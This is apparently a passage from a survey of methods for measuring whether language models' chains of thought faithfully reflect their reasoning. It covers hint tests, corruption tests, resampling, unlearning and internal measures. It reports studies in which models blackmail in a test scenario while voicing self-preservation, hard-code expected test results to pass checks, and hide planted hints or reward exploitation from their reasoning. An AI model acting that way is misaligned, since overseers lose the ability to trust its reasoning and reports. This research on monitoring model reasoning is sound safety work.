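They were right to doubt it, because the arithmetic alone would produce much of this correlation. A model that answers every question correctly both with and without a CoT never changes an answer. With four options, its normalised score is 1 / 0.25 = 4, whatever its CoTs contain. A model that guesses evenly among the options scores 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. A fair comparison of two models with this kind of test requires at least that the questions be ones that both answer equally accurately without a CoT.

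*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* uses a measure that doesn't have this built-in link. A language model first maps which earlier steps each step needs. In the museum CoT, step 4 needs step 3, which gives the cost of one visit, but it doesn't need the children's ages from step 2 once step 3 is there. The method then measures how much the tested model's predictions depend on the steps it needs and how much they depend on the others:

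Unfaithfulness = dependence on other steps / total dependence on earlier steps

If the needed steps account for 0.9 units of dependence and the others for 0.1, unfaithfulness is 10%. Across several models and datasets, this measure had no consistent relationship with correctness. For example, Qwen3-30B's score for the answer step tended to be slightly lower when the answer was wrong on two maths datasets, but higher on a set of questions that require combining several facts. The same score rose with the model's uncertainty about its answer in every case, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. Uncertainty may therefore confound this measure, though correctness doesn't seem to.

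These results are compatible with those of Bentham and colleagues, who compared models across tasks and tested whether the CoT changed the answer at all. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* compares right and wrong answers from the same model on the same dataset, and measures how the model's reliance on earlier steps is split between steps it needs and steps it doesn't. An easy question may reduce the total reliance without changing that split.

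For the same reason, the newer measure can miss the failure that corruption tests are designed to detect. It counts only dependence on earlier steps, not how much of the answer came directly from the question. If a model ignored its CoT, there would be very little dependence to divide, and the ratio could be high or low. There is some evidence that the measure detects hidden influences, though the effects are small. When the researchers told Qwen3-30B that an expert agreed with its answer and instructed it not to mention this, the answer's unfaithfulness rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one of the maths datasets.

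### Edits that a model would never write

Corruption tests also assume that a model processes an altered CoT as it would its own. But a model's own reasoning rarely stops halfway or turns into a row of dots. The strangeness of the altered text might itself change the answer, which would make the model look more reliant on its reasoning than it is. Or the model might detect the alteration and ignore the text, which would make it look less reliant than it is.

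For example, Yee and colleagues replaced ten random characters in the text before a planted error, leaving all the numbers alone. Claude 3 Opus recovered from between 62% and 70% of the errors without these typos, depending on the set of problems, and from at least 98% with them, almost always without visibly correcting the error. The typos had no bearing on the maths, but they made the model's reasoning look far less faithful by the adding-mistakes score.

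Ye and colleagues try to limit the problem by rejecting edits that change the length by more than two tokens or that are much less predictable to the model than the original text. This keeps out the oddest text, but a fluent sentence can still be one the model would never have written at that point.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) propose having the model write the alternative sentences. To test a sentence, they keep everything before it and have the model continue from there many times. They then compare the final answers from runs where the new sentence differs in meaning with those from runs that kept the original sentence. Because the model writes every continuation, the CoT should contain no text that the model would be unlikely to produce.

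The researchers can also use this approach to insert an idea. To test the effect of doubt, for example, they sample many possible next sentences and keep the ones that express doubt. They compared this with inserting sentences they had written by hand or taken from other chains of thought. In their main test, a reasoning model has the opportunity to blackmail a man over an affair, and they insert sentences that might discourage it from doing so.

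The borrowed and handwritten sentences had almost no effect on how often models chose blackmail. Resampled sentences, which the model had produced in context, had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail altogether. The models had no visible reaction to 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones. An experimenter who used only handwritten edits might have concluded that the CoT hardly mattered. Part of the difference could come from what the sentences said, though, because software matched them only roughly by meaning and some resampled sentences may have expressed stronger doubts.

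Resampling also helps when a model repeats an idea after an experimenter removes it. Macar and colleagues keep resampling until the idea no longer appears later in the CoT, and only then measure the effect on the outcome. They define an idea's resilience as the number of attempts this takes. Statements about self-preservation, such as that the model's survival comes before ethics, disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. All types of sentence had looked about equally important when the researchers removed sentences only once and let the ideas come back.

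Some of that contrast is expected. A run in which no blackmail plan ever appears is unlikely to end in blackmail, so selecting such runs almost guarantees a large effect. The finding about self-preservation is more informative because the selection does not guarantee a small effect.

The method requires a lot of compute (the main experiments used 100 continuations for each sentence) and a model that can continue from a partly written CoT. It also can't test a sentence that the model would almost never produce. If a model reliably multiplies 3 by 8 correctly, resampling won't produce a natural CoT in which the adults pay 28 euros, so the experimenter has to insert that mistake by hand.

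## Planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning admits it

A *hint test* adds a cue to the question that points to a particular answer, instead of altering the CoT as corruption tests do. The friend's remark in the museum example is a cue of this kind. If the model switches to the answer the cue points to, the cue probably influenced it, and the experimenter can check whether the CoT mentions the cue. Researchers call explicit mention of a factor that influenced the answer *verbalisation*.

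Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) established the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased prompts by means such as arranging the worked examples so that the answers followed a pattern, or attributing an answer to an authority. These biases changed the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks without being mentioned in their chains of thought, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. Social stereotypes sometimes influenced answers without being mentioned either, according to Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*.

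Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, planted single words instead of suggestions. One question described a musician in a black suit and asked whether the description implied "a tall person in a suit". The model answered that this was undetermined, because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is reasonable, but it explained the switch by saying that a man is not a tall person and didn't mention the colour.

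To find such words, they trained a small language model to propose insertions and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. For one of their models, the two methods together found answer-changing insertions for 67% of the questions in a set about sentence pairs. In 55% of those cases, or 37% of all the questions, the explanation left out the inserted word. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading this as an overall rate of unfaithfulness, because they searched for failures and a longer search could find more. They also concede that an inserted word might shift the model's attention to another part of the sentence, which would be the real reason for the new answer.

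### Counting the answers that switched

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the hint test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long CoTs, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
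4. Count how many of those CoTs credit the hint.

They used six kinds of hint. Three present the answer as an expert's opinion (sycophancy), as the model's own earlier answer (consistency), or as part of the question's metadata. A fourth shows the answer the automatic grader marks as correct, and a fifth offers an answer obtained through unauthorised access. The sixth is a visual pattern that reveals the answer.

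Some switches have nothing to do with the hint, because any extra text can tip a close decision. A CoT can't credit a hint that played no part, so these switches lower the score unfairly. Chen and colleagues correct for this with a factor α, which Luo and colleagues restate as follows:

Corrected score = min(raw score / α, 1)

Here α is the share of switches that the hint caused. It can be estimated from the answers that moved somewhere else. Suppose that each question has *n* options, that a share *p* of the answers moves to the hinted option, and that a share *q* moves to an option that is neither the original nor the hinted one. There are *n* − 2 such options, so each attracts about *q* / (*n* − 2) by chance. If the hinted option attracts the same amount by chance, then:

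α = 1 − *q* / ((*n* − 2) × *p*)

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. With the hint, 240 answers move to the hinted option and 80 move to one of the other two options, about 40 to each. So about 40 of the 240 switches were due to chance, and α is 200/240, or 0.83. If 60 of the 240 CoTs credit the hint, the raw score is 25%, and dividing by α gives a corrected score of 30%.

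The division assumes that no CoT attributes a chance switch to the hint. If some do, the corrected score is too high. The estimate of α also assumes that chance switches spread evenly across the other options, although a tempting wrong option will attract more of them. A more direct check would replace the hint with a neutral sentence and count how many answers change.

Open-ended questions mostly avoid the problem. In an example from *CRoS* (2026), the prompt's metadata gave the answer as 0.24609375. One model wrote out 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, which is 0.234375, but reported the product as 0.24609375 and never mentioned the metadata. It had answered correctly without the hint, and it was very unlikely to reach that particular wrong number by chance.

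### How often models credit the hint

Averaged over the hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's *Lie to Me* also treats the 39% as an average, but Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) at one point gives it as the rate for sycophancy hints alone. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so the omissions don't seem to be simply due to a lack of space.

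Chen and colleagues also tested outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers regardless of what its CoT contains. Such training could improve faithfulness by making the model rely more on its CoT and so report more of what influences it. According to Young, faithfulness scores improved only modestly before levelling off. When models were trained to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged this in their CoTs less than 2% of the time.

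Jia and colleagues later trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems without hints and tested it with wrong hints during training. As training went on, the model became less likely to acknowledge a wrong hint in its chain of thought when its answer followed that hint.

Low scores are not limited to the two models that Chen and colleagues tested, which are now old. Luo and colleagues added casual user opinions, such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options", to 2,000 questions. The corrected scores were 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12.0% for Gemma-4-12B.

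They then told the models to ignore any opinion the user expressed, and the scores fell to 1.9% and 0%. The hint test counts only answers that the hint changes, so the score can fall even when fewer answers are silently influenced. For example, a hint might change 100 answers before the instruction, 20 of which acknowledge it, and 10 answers afterward, none of which do. The score would drop from 20% to zero, while the number of silently influenced answers would drop from 80 to 10. A hint score should therefore be reported with the share of all answers that the hint changed.

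Most of these tests use hints that point to a wrong answer, which makes it easy to notice when the model switches its answer. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) also includes correct hints. The difference could matter a great deal, because a model that acknowledges wrong hints may still not mention correct ones. Young cites a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

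### Comparing what mattered with what the explanation mentions

A model could pass the inserted-word test by copying the whole question into every explanation. The explanation would always include the decisive word, but it wouldn't show readers which word that was. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out this flaw in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. They also pointed out that the test, like the yes-or-no version of the filler test, records only whether the top answer changes, not how far the probabilities move.

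Their remedy is to measure the inserted word's influence by the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute changes in the options' probabilities, and to correlate this distance with whether the explanation mentions the word. In one example, a text about a carriage pulled by four horses leaves open whether the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifts the model's probabilities by 0.7, and the new explanation states that the horses are joyous and so not scrawny. Mentioning the word after such a large shift counts as evidence of faithfulness.

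Suppose four inserted words shift the probabilities by 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, and 0. If the explanations mention only the first two words, the correlation is 0.91. If they mention only the first and third, it is 0.37. The highest possible correlation here is 0.91, because a word is either mentioned or not, while its influence can vary by degree. Mentioning every word earns no credit, because there are then no unmentioned words to compare against. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proves that, in general, mentions unrelated to influence give an expected correlation of zero in large samples.

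The change affected the results for the Llama 2 models that Siegel and colleagues tested. On a set of commonsense questions, explanations omitted the decisive word in only 24% to 32% of cases, the lowest rates among three datasets. But the correlations were just 0.04 to 0.08, because the explanations repeated much of the question whether or not it mattered. On the sentence pairs, omissions were more common (29% to 46%), yet the correlation reached 0.41 for the largest model.

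*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images. Surprisingly, explanations written after the answer had a higher correlation than CoTs written before it in all 16 comparisons, with averages of 0.303 and 0.200 on one dataset. The later explanations can't have influenced the answers, but the correlation measures how well a text reports what mattered, which it can do without having played any part in the decision.

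Planted words are still artificial. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to concepts already in a question. For each concept, it measures a *causal effect*, which is how far the answers shift when the concept changes, and an *explanation-implied effect*, which is how often the explanations present the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score for a question is how well these two effects align across its concepts, and the score for a dataset is the average over its questions.

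Luo and colleagues reproduce a case from that work in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. It chose candidate A in 26% of 100 trials when A was a 54-year-old man and B was a 26-year-old woman, and in 70% when only the genders were swapped. GPT-3.5 cited traits or skills in about 84% of its explanations and age in about 67%, but it never cited gender.

The causal effect of gender, measured as a total variation distance, is 0.44. Suppose that changing the applicants' traits shifts the answers by 0.30 and changing their ages shifts them by 0.05. The correlation between these effects and the citation rates is then −0.64, so a reader who trusted the explanations would have the influences nearly backwards. With only three concepts, changing one value can greatly alter the correlation, so a score for a single question means little. Concepts also overlap, so removing someone's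 age may change what a remark about experience suggests. The measured effect of age would then be partly an effect of experience.

### Catching a rationalisation without a hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, ask a model a comparison in both directions, in separate conversations and without planted cues. For the museum, the pair might be "Is the museum older than the town hall?" and "Is the town hall older than the museum?" If the two differ in age, the correct answer to one question is yes and to the other is no.

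A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong once, though each CoT may look sensible when read alone. One might date the museum to 1880 and the other to 1910, each supporting a yes. This suggests that the model favored "yes" first and then chose dates to fit. One contradictory pair doesn't establish that, because a model unsure of a date may guess differently each time. The evidence is much stronger if the model leans the same way over many runs and many similar pairs.

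Testing with paired questions doesn't require inserting a suspicious sentence that a real user would never write, but it reveals a contradiction without identifying the cause. An experimenter who plants a hint knows what to look for in the CoT, whereas a paired question shows only that the stated reasons can't fully explain both answers.

### One set of answers and three scores

Young's two 2026 studies suggest that the last step of a hint test, deciding whether a CoT credits the hint, can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Lie to Me*, Young ran 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 exam and graduate-level science questions, with and without hints modelled on those of Chen and colleagues. The five text-based hints moved 10,276 answers to the hinted option.

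Young then had three classifiers label those same 10,276 CoTs:

- A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found that 74.4% acknowledged the hint.
- A pipeline that used the patterns first and sent the remaining CoTs to a panel of three LLM judges put the figure at 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, working alone and asked whether the answer depended on the hint, put it at 69.7%.

The disagreement was concentrated in certain kinds of hint:

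| Hint | Answers that switched | Credited, by the pipeline | Credited, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

(The published rates for the text patterns alone don't add up. Broken down by hint type they average 81.9%, not 74.4%, so one set of figures must be wrong. The other two classifiers' figures are consistent.)

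For sycophancy hints, Sonnet applied a stricter standard than the pipeline when judging whether the same CoTs acknowledged the hint. The pipeline accepted 883 CoTs that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only two that the pipeline rejected. Kappa was 0.06 and could hardly have been higher, given that the pipeline accepted 97% of the CoTs and Sonnet accepted 54%. The low value therefore doesn't indicate near-random labels, as it normally would.

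The two standards are *mention* of the hint and *dependence* on it. In a typical disputed CoT, the model notes that a professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and concludes that it "also" arrives at B. The text patterns count this as an acknowledgement because they match "professor suggested". Sonnet does not, because it takes the chemistry to be the stated reason. Young considers both readings defensible, and as readings of the text they are. But the experimenter also knows that the model gave a different answer before the professor's suggestion was added. Unless the switch was chance, the claim to have reached B independently is probably false, and a test of reasoning faithfulness should not give it full credit. The mention standard is enough for someone who only wants to be alerted that an outside opinion was present.

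The choice of classifier also changes which model looks best. Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was in the top two under both, and Seed-1.6-Flash was last under both. Young recommends reporting a range of results from at least two classifiers. A range is better than a single number, but no human labelled these CoTs, so we don't know whether the correct figure lies inside it.

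DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Sonnet as judge, nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the gap to blunter hints, possible changes in the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The correction for chance switches can't explain the gap, because Young's formula omits it and adding it could only raise the 74.8%.

That correction could matter more for comparisons between hints. Consistency hints changed the answer in only 650 of 5,976 runs, so chance may account for a large share of those changes. The sixth hint, which only reordered the options to put the target first, changed it in 186. If 186 of the 650 were also due to chance, the Sonnet score for consistency hints would rise from 35.5% to about 50%. The same adjustment would raise the score for sycophancy hints from 53.9% to 59%, so consistency hints would still score lowest, but by a much smaller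 margin.

A reader's chances of seeing the hint acknowledged also depend on whether they can see the reasoning trace or only the final answer. Using keywords alone, Young found some acknowledgement in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. Another possible explanation is that final answers are often short statements of the result, with little room for how the model reached it.

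### Whether leaving out the hint makes a CoT unfaithful

In their ACL 2026 paper, Zaman and Srivastava accept that chains of thought (CoTs) often omit hints, but they object to calling those CoTs unfaithful when they may only be incomplete. In their own tests of three small models, at least 80% of the CoTs for switched answers omitted the hint.

They test this with a measure called *faithful@k*. For each question they generate 128 CoTs with the hint present and keep those that reach the hinted answer. If *n* CoTs remain and *c* of them credit the hint, the chance of finding at least one that credits it in a random selection of *k* is:

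faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If 40 CoTs remain and 4 credit the hint, the chance that a sample includes at least one of those 4 is 10% for a sample of one CoT, 61% for eight, and 88% for sixteen.

When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, gemma-3-4b's score rose close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, while two Llama models' scores stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in metadata, or black squares marked the answer, reading more CoTs hardly raised any of the three models' scores. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the professor's opinion shaped the reasoning every time, even though the CoTs only sometimes mentioned it. They argue that if the CoTs were only occasionally faithful, the score would rise less steadily and would follow a similar pattern for every hint.

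This argument doesn't work. faithful@k can never fall as *k* grows, whatever the reason for the omissions, because a larger selection can only add chances to find a mention. The difference between hints can be explained by how often CoTs mention each one. If 10% of CoTs mention a hint, its score will be high by *k* = 16, but if only one in 128 does, the score will be 12.5%. The paper's abstract also attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but generating more CoTs doesn't give any one of them more tokens.

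The small number of changed answers also weakens the flat result for black squares. This hint changed only 69 of gemma's answers to 2,376 school science questions, about 3%, and some of those may have changed by chance, with no influence to report. The metadata hint changed 2,282 answers to the same questions.

Their mediation results support part of the objection more strongly, because CoTs that omitted a hint still made the hinted answer more likely. Metadata mostly influenced the answer directly, while the black squares worked more through the CoT. In Qwen-3-32B, the CoTs written in response to metadata even lowered the probability of the hinted answer, so the hint's influence can't have come through them.

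Zaman and Srivastava got similarly mixed results when they applied the filler test to gemma's CoTs that left out the professor hint. The answer changed for 531 of 1,181 school science questions, which shows that many of those CoTs affected the answer. It changed for none of 83 questions from another set.

A chain of thought that omits the hint can still be part of how the model reached its answer, but a reader can't learn about the hint from it. In one example, a model given a hint started treating an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be kept clear. That misreading may well have led it to the hinted answer, but a reader would attribute the mistake to confusion about electricity.

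The omission would be more serious in the nursing case. Even if the explanations were accurate about skills and age, an employer reading them would not have learned that swapping the applicants' genders reversed the choice. An explanation can reasonably leave out one of a thousand small influences, but not a factor that changes the decision on its own.

Zaman and Srivastava suggest describing the hint test as a measure of whether a model reports a known intervention, which is the most accurate description of it. A low score means that the CoT is a poor place to look for that kind of influence, even for someone who reads many of them, though it doesn't prove that the rest of the CoT is false. When metadata changed those 2,282 answers, the judge found only 10 CoTs that credited it. The judge was unreliable, but most of the CoTs could have reported the hint only if it had missed more than a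 thousand acknowledgements.

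## Measuring faithfulness from inside the model

Hint tests and corruption tests change some text and record what the model writes in response. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that these tests measure self-consistency, or how well a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. A faithful model should be self-consistent, but an unfaithful one can be too, since different parts of its network might produce an answer and an explanation that agree.

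They compare such a test to a police interrogation. A suspect whose story stays consistent may be honest, or the officer may not have asked the right question yet. A test that looked inside the model would be more like a lie detector.

They also ran eight existing tests and a new one on 11 models. On one set of sentence pairs, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. The tests may measure different aspects of faithfulness, so this disagreement doesn't prove that they all fail. The argument is slightly too strong for corruption tests. If altering a CoT changes the answer, the text had a causal effect, which is a fact about how the model works, although the test can't show what the model did with the text.

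### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each token in the prompt contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. It uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing credit among contributors. The calculation starts with the whole prompt hidden and reveals its tokens one at a time. A token's Shapley value is how much the probability of the output rises when that token appears, averaged over every possible order. Long prompts have too many combinations to try, so CC-SHAP uses a random sample.

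It then turns each token's value φ into a share of the total:

Share of token *j* = φ<sub>j</sub> / (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φ<sub>N</sub>|)

An input token that makes the output less likely gets a negative share. For an explanation, CC-SHAP calculates the input tokens' shares for each token the model writes, then averages them.

Suppose the museum prompt had only three tokens. The probability of "8 euros" is 0.15 with all three hidden and 0.95 with all three visible, so their Shapley values must add up to 0.80:

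| Token | Shapley value for the answer | Share for the answer | Average share for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| child | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| friend | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The score is the cosine similarity of the last two columns, which can range from −1 to 1:

CC-SHAP = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) / (√0.54 × √0.42) = 0.44

The friend's remark mostly drove the answer but hardly affected the explanation, so the score is well below 1.

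CC-SHAP assumes that a faithful explanation depends on the same parts of the prompt as the answer, in similar proportions. Parcalabescu and Frank treat this as a necessary condition for faithfulness but call their score a measure of self-consistency. If the friend's remark had influenced the explanation as strongly as it influenced the answer, the score would be 1, even if the explanation read "Adults pay 8 euros" and never mentioned the friend, because CC-SHAP measures which words influenced the explanation and does not check its content. The answer and the explanation could also depend on the same words through different computations.

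The scores are also hard to interpret. Averages for each model and task ranged from −0.37 to 0.35. GPT-2, a model from 2019, had the highest average, on a task where its accuracy was no better than guessing.

### Erasing what a step states

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, object to corruption tests for another reason. Deleting a fact from the CoT doesn't remove it from the model's parameters, so the model may still use it. Their method tries to remove it from the parameters.

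Suppose a model learned the museum's prices in training, and someone asks it, without supplying the notice, whether a nine-year-old has to pay. Its CoT reads, "Children under 12 enter free. Nine is under 12." It answers "no". The test then works as follows:

1. Ask the question with and without a CoT, and keep it only if the answers match.
2. Take one sentence of the CoT and train a copy of the model to find that sentence less probable, while keeping its other predictions close to the original's.
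3. Ask the copy the question again, without a CoT.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy for each sentence.

If the answer changes, the method counts the sentence as one the model used. The training targets only content words, such as nouns and numbers, because earlier attempts often damaged the model's ability to write out reasoning.

A whole CoT gets a binary score, and each step gets a proportional one:

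Binary score = 1 if unlearning any single step changes the answer, and 0 otherwise

Proportional score = *p*(original answer) before unlearning − *p*(original answer) after

If unlearning "Children under 12 enter free" lowers the probability of "no" from 0.90 to 0.35, that step scores 0.55. The answer flips to "yes", so the chain of thought scores 1. If unlearning "Nine is under 12" lowers the probability only to 0.85, that step scores 0.05.

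Training a model to forget one sentence can damage its other abilities, so Tutek and colleagues used three controls. *Efficacy*, the percentage by which the sentence's probability fell, averaged 19% to 72% depending on the model and dataset. *Specificity*, the share of answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset that stayed the same, averaged 95% to 99.5%. The third control, accuracy on the MMLU exam questions, hardly changed.

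Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of chains of thought. In 12 of 16 comparisons, more chains of thought counted as faithful under unlearning than under the adding-mistakes test, and the researchers conclude that text-level tests may underestimate faithfulness. They call their score a lower bound, because the unlearning may fail or the model may have another way to reach the same answer.

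The specificity figures suggest that some of these changes were accidents. For LLaMA-3-8B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, unlearning a step changed 4.3% of the answers to other questions. A CoT has about five steps, and it scores 1 if unlearning any one of them changes the answer. If accidents are independent and as common on the tested questions as on the others, about 20% of CoTs would score 1 by accident. In total, 31% scored 1. The true accident rate could be lower, since accidents may cluster on a few borderline questions. For Phi-3 on a set of science questions, the same calculation gives 2.5% by accident against a measured 39%, so accidents are a much less likely explanation for that result. Unlearning a step from an unrelated CoT and then asking the original question would measure the accident rate directly.

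Tutek and colleagues chose factual questions because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic. A model may store the museum's age limit as a fairly specific association, but it can work out 3 × 8 with a skill it uses in many other calculations. Training it to forget "3 × 8 = 24" might leave that skill intact or damage arithmetic in general. The procedure's first step also excludes any problem that the model answers differently without a CoT, which rules out many of the harder calculations.

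The link to reasoning depends on the assumption that matching answers imply matching reasoning, which Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020. Every answer in the test comes from a model with no CoT, so the test shows whether the knowledge in a step matters when the model answers directly. The model may do something different when it writes the CoT. Zaman and Srivastava applied the method to CoTs that omit a planted hint. The no-CoT restriction matters even more there, because it leaves only the questions on which the hint produces the hinted answer without a CoT.

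People were poor judges of which steps mattered. In a study of 100 examples, their ratings of how well a step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the proportional scores.

### Following information through the CoT

Jia and colleagues require a faithful CoT to be *complete*, meaning that the prompt adds no further information about the answer; *sufficient*, meaning that the CoT contains enough to determine the answer; and *necessary*, meaning that changing the CoT would change the answer. A CoT can have one of these properties without the others. For instance, it might contain enough to determine the answer even though the model takes the answer directly from the prompt.

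They measure sufficiency by *entropy*, the uncertainty of a second model that sees only the CoT. For completeness and necessity, they use attention masking, which stops the answer from drawing directly on some of the earlier tokens. They then measure how far the answer probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

Entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

KL divergence = Σ *p* log₂(*p* / *q*)

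In the KL formula, *p* is the probability of each answer with everything visible and *q* is its probability with something masked.

Suppose that in the version of the museum case where the friend paid 12 euros, the only possible answers are 8 and 12. With both the prompt and the CoT visible, the model answers 12 with probability 0.80. That probability falls to 0.30 when the prompt is masked and to 0.60 when the CoT is masked. The second model, which reads only the CoT, also gives 12 a probability of 0.30.

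| Property | Measure | Better score | Museum case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Entropy of the second model's answer | Lower | 0.88 bits |
| Completeness | KL divergence after masking the prompt | Lower | 0.77 bits |
| Necessity | KL divergence after masking the CoT | Higher | 0.13 bits |

This CoT does badly on all three. The second model can't predict the answer from it, and the model's own answer depends more on the prompt than on the CoT.

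Jia and colleagues also measure completeness and necessity with gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change in each token's internal representation would affect the answer. The prompt's share of the total sensitivity should be low and the CoT's share high. If the prompt accounts for 6 units, the CoT for 3, and the answer's own tokens for 1, the prompt's share is 0.6 and the CoT's is 0.3.

Jia and colleagues checked these measures against how often two models acknowledged hints. Only the entropy and gradient measures ranked Qwen3-8B, which acknowledged hints more often, above DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The KL measure of necessity reversed this order because masking the CoT changed Qwen's answers less. Every prompt in the test contained a hinted answer that the model had adopted, so a model could copy that answer from the prompt once the CoT was masked, whether or not it had used the CoT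 before. This may explain the reversal, although they attribute it only to an unspecified bias.

A separate problem with the KL measure of completeness is that, when a model is almost certain of its answer, the measure depends heavily on exactly how certain it is. Jia and colleagues therefore prefer the two gradient measures, but these aren't independent of each other. The shares of the prompt, the CoT, and the answer always add up to 1, so when the prompt's share falls, the CoT's usually rises, and vice versa. Each share is also a sum over tokens, so a longer CoT could score better just because it has more tokens.

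All these measures assume that influence passing through the CoT's tokens passes through the text's meaning. Masking the prompt from the answer doesn't guarantee this, because the model still attends to the prompt while it processes the CoT. Its internal representation of a CoT token can therefore carry information about the friend's remark even if no word mentions it. The gradient measures do count this as influence from the prompt, but they describe only the effect of very small changes.

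### Training on the CoT's share of the signal

Jia and colleagues also tried to make models more faithful. They kept the usual reinforcement learning rewards but changed how the model learned from them. In their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, only the CoT's tokens contribute directly to parameter updates.

They first trained a small Gemma 3 model on arithmetic questions containing a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed the guess, even when it was wrong, and rarely mentioned it. CoT Gradient raised the share of chains of thought containing the guessed number and improved accuracy on questions with a wrong guess.

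When a model follows a guess in the prompt, its chain of thought (CoT) may contain the guessed number only because it states the answer, so the number's presence doesn't establish that the model acknowledged the guess. A better check changed the guess in either the prompt or the CoT and compared the effects on the answer. As ordinary training went on, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient, the two effects stayed about equal or changing the CoT had the larger effect.

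In a second experiment, models repaired faulty programs and were rewarded when the programs passed tests the models could see. They learned to cheat by writing the tests' expected results into the programs. Nearly all the programs from the 4-billion-parameter model passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed hidden ones. After ordinary training, the CoTs almost never revealed the cheating. Models trained with CoT Gradient still cheated, but their CoTs often contained the stored results. In one published example, the CoT described general bug fixes and then included the stored results as code, so a reader would have had to read the code to notice them.

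In the last experiment, Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged wrong hints less often after ordinary training on maths problems. With CoT Gradient, the model matched the accuracy of ordinary training and followed wrong hints about as often, but it continued to acknowledge them explicitly at a stable rate. These are small models, and the method improved disclosure more than resistance to hints.

### When the answer forms

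Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compare when an answer becomes detectable inside a model with when the CoT states it. They use the *logit lens*, which takes the model's internal state partway through its layers and converts it into word probabilities as if it were the final state. At the end of each step, they treat the model as committed if the correct answer has a probability above 0.3. They also check whether that answer has appeared in the CoT so far. Their main score is:

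Agreement = steps where both or neither have happened / all steps

Suppose a chain of thought has five steps, the model commits to an answer at step 2, and the text first gives the answer at step 5. The two labels match only at steps 1 and 5, so agreement is 40%.

Agreement averaged 61.9% across nine open models and seven benchmarks, ranging from 4.4% to 91.6% depending on the model and benchmark. Li and colleagues classified 58.0% of the mismatches as *confabulated steps*, in which the answer's probability changed by less than 0.02. They interpret these as text the model kept writing after its answer was fixed.

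The definition sets no minimum probability, so not every such step supports that interpretation. If the text has already stated the correct answer but its logit-lens probability stays at 0.05, the step still counts as confabulated. The researchers estimate that 85% of these steps came from CoTs in which the model had not committed to an answer at least two steps before the text gave it. Many of these steps therefore can't be part of a long stretch of writing after an early decision.

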